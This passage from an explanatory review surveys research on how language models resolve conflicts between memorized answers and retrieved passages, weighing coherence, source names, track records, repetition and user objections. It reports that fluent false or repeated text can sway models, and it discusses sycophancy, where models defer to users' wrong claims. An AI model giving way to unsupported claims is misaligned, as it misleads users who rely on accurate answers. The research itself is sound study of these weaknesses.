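3. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. In a sample of 200 that the researchers labeled by hand, the program was right 99% of the time.
4. They showed the model its own background text and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question.
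5. They showed the model rival passages, either alone or together with its own background text. It had to choose between its memorized answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

The questions came from PopQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. For ChatGPT, 7,949 of the 14,267 PopQA questions passed all the checks.

The researchers also tried the older method on PopQA, swapping names in the model's own background text. The models tended to answer from memory, even though they were instructed to use the evidence. For example, when a passage said that London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. When the passages were written from scratch, the models tended to follow the evidence instead. The table shows the memorization ratio, here the share of memorized answers among replies that chose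 either the memorized or the rival answer.

| Model (2023) | PopQA, two rival passages | PopQA, one passage per side | StrategyQA, two rival passages | StrategyQA, one passage per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% | 2.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% | 13.0% | 72.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 18.1% | 55.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 52.3% | 9.5% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 58.4% | 11.5% | 84.5% |
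| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 58.4% | 11.6% | 57.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 87.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 51.7% | 32.1% | 53.1% |

The low ratios on PopQA reflect both justified and mistaken concessions. Without evidence, ChatGPT had answered about as many PopQA questions wrongly (44.4%) as correctly (44.6%), so many of the rival passages were true.

When both sides have a passage, Xie and colleagues describe the preference for memory as confirmation bias. The ratios alone don't prove this. Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong passages on opposite sides cancel out and leave the model with its prior odds, so a model that was confident in its answer should keep it nearly every time. Ratios of 43% and 65% are well below that. The order of the passages also mattered for most models. On PopQA, Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33.3% when its own text came first and 82.8% when the rival passage did.

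A better argument for bias comes from a test that reduced one side's passage to a bare answer. When ChatGPT was given full passages for both sides, it chose the rival answer 56.7% of the time. That fell to 18.8% when the rival passage was cut to its answer alone, but cutting the model's own passage in the same way made almost no difference. This asymmetry could be a bias, or it could be because the model already had the detail supporting its own answer in its weights.

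These experiments cannot isolate coherence either. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark that changes the facts in a document while keeping its structure fixed, notes that rewriting a passage can change where the evidence appears and what reasoning the question requires. Rewriting may also add new support for a claim. For example, one coherent but implausible passage written by ChatGPT said that Néma, a town in Mauritania, was the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cited the official government website and said Néma had a royal palace.

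Jeripity Venkata also argues that models in older studies kept their memorized answers because swapping a new answer into a passage made it incoherent. In his own study, though, a single sentence was usually enough to change a model's answer. A sentence on its own avoids the problem because it has no surrounding text to contradict it.

### Real documents

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) used real passages to correct answers that models had got wrong. They took six collections of questions, each question paired with a passage that contained the right answer. For each model, they kept only the questions it got wrong without the passage. They then removed cases in which the wrong answer did not contradict the passage, for instance because it was only too broad. For Llama 2 7B, this left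 6,916 of the 12,836 questions in the Natural Questions collection. Each model then answered its remaining questions again, this time with the passage.

Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in only 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the collection, and Mixtral 8x7B in 0.1% to 6.2%. Averaged over the collections, each model switched to the right answer about 77% of the time. In most of the other cases, it gave a new answer that the scoring program marked wrong. The researchers checked 100 of these answers from Mixtral by hand and found that 42 were in the wrong format and 23 were right. The scores therefore understate how well the models read the passages.

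Kortukov and colleagues contrast the low rates at which models kept their answers with the 20% and 75% that Longpre and colleagues had reported. Coherence is only one possible reason for the gap. The newer study also differed in using instruction-following models, true passages and questions the models had got wrong. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so they should adopt the passage's answer more easily on such questions, however well the passage is written. Scoring also affected the measured rates. When the researchers skipped the filtering and counted only exact matches as correct, Llama 2 7B appeared to keep 2.1% to 9.2% of its wrong answers.

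Many of the wrong answers that models kept were mentioned in the passage. For example, one question asked who headlined the Super Bowl halftime show. According to the passage, Coldplay did, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model kept its original answer, Beyoncé. Llama 2 7B was 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong answer if the passage mentioned it, depending on the collection.

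To test whether mentioning a model's wrong answer caused the model to keep it, the researchers added that answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept rose from 1.4% to 12.5%. Masking the wrong answer in passages that already contained it lowered the share, but by less than two percentage points in every dataset. Masking did not generally produce more right answers, which suggests that the models had also misread some passages.

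This effect could matter a good deal in disputes, because the model's wrong first answer is in its context even if the new passage never mentions it. Kortukov and colleagues did not test conversations, but their finding is consistent with the experiment in which Gemma 3 12B was less likely to change an answer when that answer was visible in its context.

### Implausible and irrelevant passages

A coherent passage can influence a model even if its content is absurd. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical evidence in which an inappropriate treatment, in some cases a toaster, replaced the real one. The models' answers varied widely without the evidence, but when they had it, most of their replies either did not mention that anything was wrong or reinterpreted the toaster as a plausible treatment.

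Irrelevant passages can also stop a model from giving its memorized answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* tested models on questions for which they had a stable memorized answer, showing them only one passage, which was irrelevant. ChatGPT gave its memorized answer 9.8% of the time and mostly chose "uncertain". Llama 2 7B chose an answer from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. When the models also had one relevant passage for each side, they gave irrelevant answers less than 3% of the time.

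*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) showed that whether a plausible passage overrides a model's memory also depends on the task. The paper defines plausibility as fit with common knowledge and basic logic. If a model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a passage attributing them to Mars's gravity is a high-plausibility contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party is a low-plausibility contradiction. A third kind of passage agrees with the model. The plausible contradictions came from existing datasets, and GPT-4o rewrote passages to make the implausible ones. The study used the same facts in five tasks.

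| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of contradictory passages |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-free | Copy the sentence that answers the question | Little effect |
| Contextual | Answer only from the passage | Lower accuracy, with no consistent advantage for plausible passages |
| Parametric | Ignore the passage and answer from memory | Lower accuracy, especially with plausible passages |
| Parametric-contextual | Combine memory and passage, and report both answers | Worse performance, with no strong preference for plausible passages |
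| Retrieval-augmented | Read a passage for each side and report both answers | Lower scores with plausible contradictions than with implausible ones |

The parametric task gives the clearest support for the idea that plausible text overrides a model's memory. Although GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage, its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Adding an explanation of why the passage's answer was right made plausible passages even harder to ignore, lowering Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 25.7% to 4.1%.

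In the contextual task, where the correct behavior was to follow the passage, the pattern did not hold. Qwen2.5-14B gave the passage's answer 70.2% of the time when the passage was plausible and 41.6% when it was not. Mistral-7B gave the passage's answer more often when the passage was implausible (38.2%) than when it was plausible (28.5%).

The retrieval-augmented task is closest to a search that returns a page for each side. All six models scored higher when the contradiction was implausible (GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 with implausible contradictions and 59.7 with plausible ones). Sun and colleagues infer that models do not necessarily rely more on more plausible text. But the score rewards a model for reporting both answers, and a reply that names only one still gets 67 out of 100, so a low score can't show which side the model preferred. The results suggest that models are worse at reporting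 a disagreement when both sides sound reasonable, which is when a user most needs to hear about it.

The two kinds of contradiction differed in explanation as well as plausibility, because GPT-4o was instructed to remove any explanations from the implausible versions. The version Sun and colleagues published in 2026 describes tests on open models only. It concludes that the harm from a conflict depends on how much the task relies on knowledge, not on plausibility alone.

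Tests like these can go wrong if another model does the grading, since the grader has memorized knowledge of its own. In a separate trial by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o marked down a reply for faithfully repeating a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn structured data into prose. When the data contradicted known facts, the average rating fell by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale with Kimi K3 as the grader, and by three to four times as much with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. The smaller effect is more credible because Kimi K3's ratings agreed better with human ratings.

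### Is coherence a reasonable sign of truth?

It can be, if false pages are more often incoherent than true ones. In the earlier example of the bridge's opening date, the odds were 9 to 1 for 1932, and a source that was right 80% of the time gave 1934. Suppose that 90% of pages with the right date are coherent, but only 30% of pages with the wrong date are. The likelihood ratio of a coherent page that gives 1934 is

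(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.3) = 12

The odds are now 9 to 12, so the model should concede. For an incoherent page with the same date, the ratio is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.57. That page should make the model slightly more confident in 1932, even though it gives the date as 1934. Under assumptions like these, T5 was right to discount the passage about war with Taiwan.

Longpre and colleagues' tests of nonsensical swaps also fit this argument. In one altered passage, the United Nations guarded the gates of heaven. When they replaced a date or number with a name, T5 returned to the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training set. They suggest that such models may, by accident, have some protection against obvious misinformation, though it was much weaker on unfamiliar questions.

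The calculation changes if fluent false text is easy to produce. Suppose that 90% of the pages with the wrong date are coherent too. The ratio for a coherent page that gives 1934 is then (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9) = 4, the same as if the model had ignored coherence, so it should keep 1932. By 2023, a single instruction was enough to make ChatGPT write false passages that misled ChatGPT itself. Coherence can still help a model spot accidental errors, such as a page that somebody updated in one place but not in another. It helps little against someone who uses a chatbot to write deliberately false text.

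Judging a page by how neatly it supports one answer can favor the worse page. A local historian might write that many guidebooks give 1932 because of an old misprint, but that the council's records show 1934. An invented page can leave out the rival date. The models that Kortukov and colleagues tested were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the passage mentioned it, so if their memorized answer had been 1932, the historian's page might have corrected them less often than a page that gave only 1934.

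## How models weigh source quality against the number of passages

A search usually returns several pages at once, so the model may have to weigh the historian's page against the invented one. Suppose the model has answered 1932 and a search finds four pages. The county archive's page gives 1932, while a travel blog, a hotel website and a forum post give 1934. Five features of these pages could affect which date the model chooses:

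- Name: who published the page.
- Record: how often the source has been right before, if the model has that information.
- Argument: what the page offers in support of its date, such as a quotation from the council's minutes.
- Number: how many passages give each date.
- Independence: whether the pages found the date separately or copied it from one another.

As the earlier example of the copied page showed, the number of passages matters only as far as they are independent.

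### Independent reports and copies

Suppose each of the three weaker pages is right 80% of the time, which gives it the same likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of 1934 as before. If the archive is right 95% of the time, its page has a ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 in favor of 1932. Two independent weaker pages have a combined ratio of 16, which is not quite enough to outweigh the archive, but three have a combined ratio of 64, which is. If the hotel and the forum user copied the date from the blog, however, the combined ratio of the three pages is only 4.

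Many real pages fall between these extremes. For example, three bloggers might attend the same talk by a historian, and each might write down the wrong date. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the evidential value of such reports. In their model, a source may be wrong, and each report may also misstate the source's claim. Each report is right 65% of the time, whatever the balance between the two kinds of error. The table shows the value of three agreeing reports from one source, and the last column converts that value into a likelihood ratio.

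| Correlation between the reports' errors | Value in independent reports | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 1.9 |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes more than half of the value that the second and third reports would otherwise add.

Using such weights requires information about how the reports are related, which their answers alone do not provide. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves this for two reports that agree. If each is right 80% of the time and the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand, the reported answer is 80% likely to be correct if one report copies the other, and about 94% likely if they are independent. The answers are the same in both cases, so no fixed rule for combining them can give the right probability in both.

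Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for nearly identical text at different outlets. Their program linked 18.9% of the articles to at least one such copy. The researchers checked 150 linked pairs and found 27 false matches, which shared only standard text such as login notices, but removing that text hardly changed the share. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so lacked the matching articles for many copies. The program also failed to link any of 600 rewrites by language models to their originals.

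### Relevance and signs of careful work

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which of two conflicting web pages a model follows. To build their dataset, ConflictingQA, they had GPT-4 write controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, then searched Google for pages supporting each answer. From each page, they kept the passage that best matched the question.

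A model then saw one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and was told to answer only from the text. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer. Wan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted only passages that had been paired with at least five opposing ones. They left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so the experiment tested the influence of the text and not of the publisher's name.

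Similarity between the passage and the question best predicted a high win rate, except with GPT-4. The researchers also edited passages and compared the effect with that of adding a harmless line, "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references to a passage or rewriting it in a more neutral tone had no effect on its win rate or lowered it. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence.

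The added line only made a passage look more relevant. Favoring passages that really are relevant makes sense, since a page that addresses the question directly is often more useful than one that mentions it in passing. Wan and colleagues conclude from earlier studies of human judgment that people pay more attention than models to references and tone, but they did not ask people to judge the same passages. Asking the models to rate single passages on a scale of 1 to 5 also did not reveal what influenced their answers, since the ratings had little relation to the win rates.

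Newer models respond strongly to signs of careful work but often fail to check them. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity. They varied how one source supported its estimate and measured how far the model's estimate moved towards that source's. When the other three sources disagreed with that source, a bare claim or technical jargon from the wrong field had little effect. A plausible description of a method moved the models most of the way to the source's estimate.

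Adding valid statistics to the method increased the source's influence further. Adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. In one case, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%, though a sample of 2,400 customers should give an interval about four percentage points wide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the interval looked suspicious but still estimated retention at 52% to 55%, although the other sources averaged about 82%.

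When the models reviewed the claim by itself, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. None caught a p-value too small for the test that produced it more than 23% of the time. Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact flaws to look for. The models that then trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket skepticism. That description is too harsh on GPT-5.4. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the analyst), the checklist lowered its score from 0.48 to 0.26 with impossible statistics, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 with valid ones. However, ordinary users would not know in advance which flaws to list.

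### The source's name

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the influence of a source's name by using fictional facts and fictional publishers. They took 373 invented people, places, organizations and other entities from an earlier dataset and changed one detail at a time, which gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. In one pair, Sarah Kim's birth date is October 15, 1986 in one table and August 14, 1987 in the other. The models had no memorized facts about these entities, and the researchers chose alternatives as plausible as the originals.

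They attributed each table to a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. The names were invented too, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and @GrantedMortal7505. They tested 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

Each model had to choose between the two details, labeled A and B. The preference measure is the change in the probability of A when the prompt names the sources:

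preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives detail A a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when A comes from a newspaper and detail B from a social media user, its preference for the newspaper is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for the detail itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders because many models strongly favored one position.

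All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. Their combined rankings put government first, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. The preference for larger circulations disappeared when the researchers relabeled the figure as an article ID, so the models were not just responding to large numbers. A person's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects.

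This order is reasonable for a date of birth, which a civil registry is likely to have on file, but it would be a poor general rule. Schuster and colleagues, who do not claim that the order is correct, mention a 1951 study in which American participants trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A source's name is also easy to fake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weigh a statement differently depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing in the conversation confirms that origin.

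The models' stated preferences often differed from those they acted on, so asking a model which source it trusts is an unreliable way to predict which one it will follow. The researchers asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing it conflicting tables, and compared the answers with its earlier choices. In 139 of 195 cases (15 comparisons for each of 13 models), the stated preference had the same direction as the model's choices but was stronger. In 38, it was significant in the opposite direction.

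Most models also rarely abstained when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". This was the best answer when neither table had a source, because nothing in the prompt favored either detail. Eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability of about 12% or less, with or without sources. The main exceptions were the larger Qwen models and the largest Llama model. Qwen2.5 32B gave the option 59.4% without sources and 45.8% with them.

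### The source's record

A source's record is better evidence than its name if the model can trust the record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources contradicted each other, along with how often each source's earlier reports had proved right. They then swapped the two records and left everything else alone. Other things being equal, a model that always chose the likelier answer would follow the better record both times, so its choices would change by 100 percentage points. (Shapira and colleagues varied a source's stated accuracy as a percentage.)

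The table shows how often models recognized which source had the better record, and how much their choices changed when the records were swapped and when the independence of the evidence varied.

| Model | Recognized the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
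| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

Qwen3.8-27B could nearly always identify the more reliable source, but this had no effect on its choices. GPT-5.4 also made little use of the sources' track records but responded strongly to whether the sources were independent. GPT-6 Sol had a low figure for independence, but it may still take copying into account. The sources' track records also varied in that test, and a model that always follows the source with the better record would show no effect of independence.

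### When the same text appears twice

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether repetition could overcome models' preference for a government source. They showed the government's version once and presented the rival social media version in three ways. The results table gives the average change in preference compared with a prompt containing one table per side.

| Who gave the rival version | Number of users | Number of rival tables | Average change |
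|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users, named above one shared table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

Two social media users who contradict one government agency are a majority of sources, so under Bayes' rule they should have the same effect whether they share one table or have separate ones. Repeating one user's table should have no effect, because it adds no new source. Instead, the models responded mainly to how often the text appeared. All 13 switched to the social media version when its table appeared twice, even if both copies named the same user. When both users shared one table, the models kept their preference for the government source. Repeating a table with no source was also usually enough to make them prefer it to a table with a named source.

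Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original order of preference.

The effect of repetition varies by task. Metales and colleagues showed four models reports of 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1%.

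| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% |

Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B. In their task, the model chose between two conflicting details, and it switched to a claim that the same user made twice. Here, it judged whether a single claim was true, and it rejected every claim that one outlet published three times. A model's response to repetition in one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond in another.

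Identical copies raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate from 64% to 76%, which was not a statistically significant increase, but different wordings raised it to 100%. Different wording doesn't show that the reporting was separate, because a language model can reword a story in seconds. Attributing the identical copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News lowered the rate to 55% for Phi-4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival agencies may look suspicious.

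### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues also fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on a narrow task, to reduce its response to repetition. They used two copies of Gemma 3 4B. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed. They trained the other, the student, to give the same probabilities for a prompt with a repeated table as the teacher gave for the prompt without the repetition. Training minimized this quantity:

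loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The first part keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second part penalizes the student for changing its answer because a table appears twice.

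The training prompts used newspapers and named people, while the test prompts used government agencies and social media users and included an instruction to consider the sources' credibility. In conflicts between a government source and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. Without repetition, the preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the student kept 72.5% of it. In conflicts between government sources and social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, while the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

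These results are promising, but they come from one small model that chose between two letters. The figures also combine the effects of training and the added instruction. Because the facts were fictional, the test could not show whether the student became more accurate. Real pages are harder to judge, because two articles with similar text may contain separate reporting. A model that learned to ignore the second article could miss independent confirmation of a claim.

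### Several real documents at once

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) extended the approach of Wan and colleagues from pairs of passages to groups. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents from Google searches, an average of 9.2 per question. As in ConflictingQA, the documents have no web addresses or dates.

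In the main experiment, Naphade recorded a model's answer without documents and then added opposing documents, up to ten in all. These were distinct web documents in one condition and another model's paraphrases of a single document in the other. The figures are averages over 200 questions, except that the number of documents needed to change an answer covers only cases in which the model changed its answer.

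| Model | Changed by distinct documents | Distinct documents needed | Changed by paraphrases | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 1.52 | 76.5% | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 1.44 | 75.6% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 1.27 | 69.8% | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 1.34 | 73.7% | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did, but it took more of them. For Llama 3.1 70B, one or two distinct documents were more effective than one or two paraphrases, but paraphrases became more effective as the number of passages grew. Naphade concludes that the models wrongly treat repetition as agreement among sources.

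The number of documents available may explain some of the difference. GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side for the average question, but a model can write as many paraphrases as the experiment needs, so the distinct documents may have run out on questions where more paraphrases eventually changed the answer. Rewriting may also have made the chosen document's argument clearer. Answer changes don't measure accuracy, and *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites other work from 2026 in which duplicates and paraphrases did little to make answers more correct, while diverse documents helped a lot.

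Repetition had less effect when the model had already been given a document for each side. In that case, Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer less often, and distinct documents influenced it more than paraphrases did. Distinct documents did not consistently have more influence than paraphrases on the smaller models.

Llama 3.1 70B slightly favored earlier passages. It was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting document came before the opposing one. The older Llama 2 7B favored the last passage, and the effect was much larger. Both results are for passages within one prompt, and order may have a different effect across conversation turns.

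#### Which document decided the answer?

Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would have the most impact if removed, then removed each document in turn and measured how much the probability of a yes changed. The model named the most influential document for only 26% of 200 questions. That is better than the roughly 11% expected from guessing at random among nine documents, but not good enough for a user to rely on the model's explanation.

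This test is difficult because if five documents all support the same answer, removing any one of them may change very little, and tiny differences then determine which document counts as most influential. Even so, the result agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that models' ratings of passages didn't match their choices.

#### Are larger models harder to persuade?

Naphade also concludes from GroupQA that larger models are less likely to change their answers, but the evidence is weak. The paper defines plasticity as the average absolute change in a model's probability of answering yes after it sees the documents. It reports 0.0074 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a tenfold difference.

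These values closely match the changes in the models' average probabilities after they saw the documents. Llama's average rose from 0.681 to 0.688, and DeepSeek's from 0.551 to 0.629. An average can change little even when the probabilities for individual questions change a lot. If a model's probability rises by 0.30 on one question and falls by 0.30 on another, its average stays the same, but its plasticity is 0.30.

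The paper's own curve, based on ten models from the Llama and Qwen families, gives very different values:

plasticity = 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

This gives about 0.15 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion, so the larger model would move about a fifth less. Differences between model families also leave much of the variation unexplained. Larger models may be somewhat harder to persuade, but these results don't support a stronger claim.

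### Telling a model to count each source once

Shao and colleagues tested whether telling models to count each source only once corrects for repetition. They gave four recent models three reports from each of two sources and told them to count only the earliest report from each source. The prompt stated the reports' reliability and how closely they depended on their source, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability exactly.

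The instruction made good answers worse when the reports were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744 cases, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to missing the correct probability by about 21 percentage points. Nearly all of that error came from the rule, so their answers without the instruction must have been close to correct. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction increased the error by about 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by the same amount when they were copies.

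A warning about copies can also have too strong an effect. Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and therefore a single source. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 hardly changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had accepted 64% of the false claims after one report, accepted none after three copies with the note. If it had counted the copies as one report, its rate should have stayed near 64%. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people, so it seems to have treated the note as evidence against the story itself.

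## The user's objection as a piece of evidence

A user who disputes an answer adds another source to the context, usually one whose track record is unknown. How much the objection should count depends on what the user says. If the model dated an event to 1932, "That's wrong" is evidence against that date but not for any other, while "It was 1934" is evidence against 1932 and for 1934. The user may also give a reason or cite a book.

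Suppose the model is 60% confident in its answer, 1932, and spreads the other 40% evenly over four other dates. Suppose also that users dispute wrong answers four times as often as right ones. An objection with no supporting evidence then lowers the probability of 1932 to 27% and raises each of the other dates from 10% to 18%. The model's answer is now probably wrong, but it is still more likely than any single alternative. The model should admit the doubt or search for evidence, because switching to another date would only be a guess. The factor of four is an assumption, since the transcripts that Biswas and Lin studied don't show which users were right.

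### Approval or evidence?

There are two main accounts of why models give way to users. According to the approval account, models have learned to please people. Developers train chatbots partly on ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate replies that agree with them higher, so a model could learn to agree even with users who are wrong.

Shapira and colleagues argue for an evidence account of factual sycophancy. Models revise their answers in response to all sorts of claims in the context, which is often useful. They become sycophantic when they give the user's claim more weight than its support justifies. A model could overrate claims in general, its user's claims in particular, or both, but the two explanations predict different results.

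| Test | Approval account predicts | Evidence account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The same claim comes from the user or an expert | The user has more influence | The expert has more influence |
| The source has a better record | Little effect | More influence |
| The user and an expert disagree | The model sides with the user | The model sides with the expert |
| The user cannot see the answer | The model gives way less | No change |
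| The user hopes for an answer but does not claim it is true | The model gives way | Little effect |
| Researchers test the model before preference training | The model rarely gives way | The model may already give way |

### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make this option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored highest. The sentence either came with the question or followed the model's correct answer, after the words "Are you sure?"

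The researchers attributed the claim to different sources. In some prompts, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" and named the option, or reported that a friend had picked it. In others, the claim came from a professor, a standard textbook or several independent sources that agreed. In the last condition, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong option.

Claims from every type of source changed some answers. Experts, reference works and agreeing sources had far more influence than the user's belief, and the tool result had especially strong influence. The user had more influence than a friend or a stranger. The same patterns appeared when the claim followed the model's answer, although the effects varied in size. Whether a model adopted a particular wrong option in one format correlated only moderately (0.49) with whether it did so in the other.

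These results fit the evidence account better, but in all of them except the tool result, the claim was part of the user's own message. A user who writes that a professor chose option C may well want the model to accept option C, so a model could defer to the professor to please the user. The tool result avoids this problem because the user had no part in it.

The researchers also had the user report what the tool had returned. This report influenced most of the models nearly as much as the tool result itself. Those models therefore responded mainly to the idea that the answer came from a lookup, and much less to whether they had done the lookup themselves.

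That is too trusting if users sometimes misreport results. Suppose there are two possible answers and a tool is right 95% of the time, which gives its result a likelihood ratio of 19. If users report the wrong one of the two answers 10% of the time, the ratio of a reported result is

(0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.86 / 0.14 ≈ 6

A fairly small risk of misreporting removes about two thirds of the likelihood ratio.

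#### Stated accuracy

In another test, the prompt gave an independent source's accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%. The models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher, as the evidence account predicts.

Following such a source can be reasonable even when it leads to a wrong answer. With ten options and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the source's choice multiplies the odds of its option over the model's by 2.25 if the source is 20% accurate, by 9 at 50% and by 81 at 90%. Even the 20% source is more accurate than chance, which is 10%. The wrong options in the study were tempting, however, and if half of a source's errors fell on the tempting option, these factors would be 0.5, 2 and 18. A model would still need prior odds of more than 18 to 1 in favor of its own answer to justify rejecting the 90% source.

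#### When the user and a professor disagree

In the direct test of priority, the user and another source endorsed different wrong options. In one prompt, a university professor gave one answer and the user believed another. The researchers swapped the two options and varied the order of the statements so that neither source always had the more tempting option or came last.

When the models changed their answers, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. This is hard to explain if their main goal is to agree with the user. The comparison excludes cases where a model kept its correct answer, so it shows which claim had more influence but not how often either one misled the model.

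#### Who will see the answer?

Shapira and colleagues then varied the audience. In some prompts, they told the model that the user would see its answer and could reply. In others, they said that only a private grader would see the answer and that the user could never find out what it was. In every prompt, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness.

Finding no difference would mean little if the models had ignored these instructions, so the researchers asked the models who would receive the answer and added a separate choice for points. In one version, an option called RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. The better choice depended on the audience in two of the four versions, while SAFE was always better in the other two.

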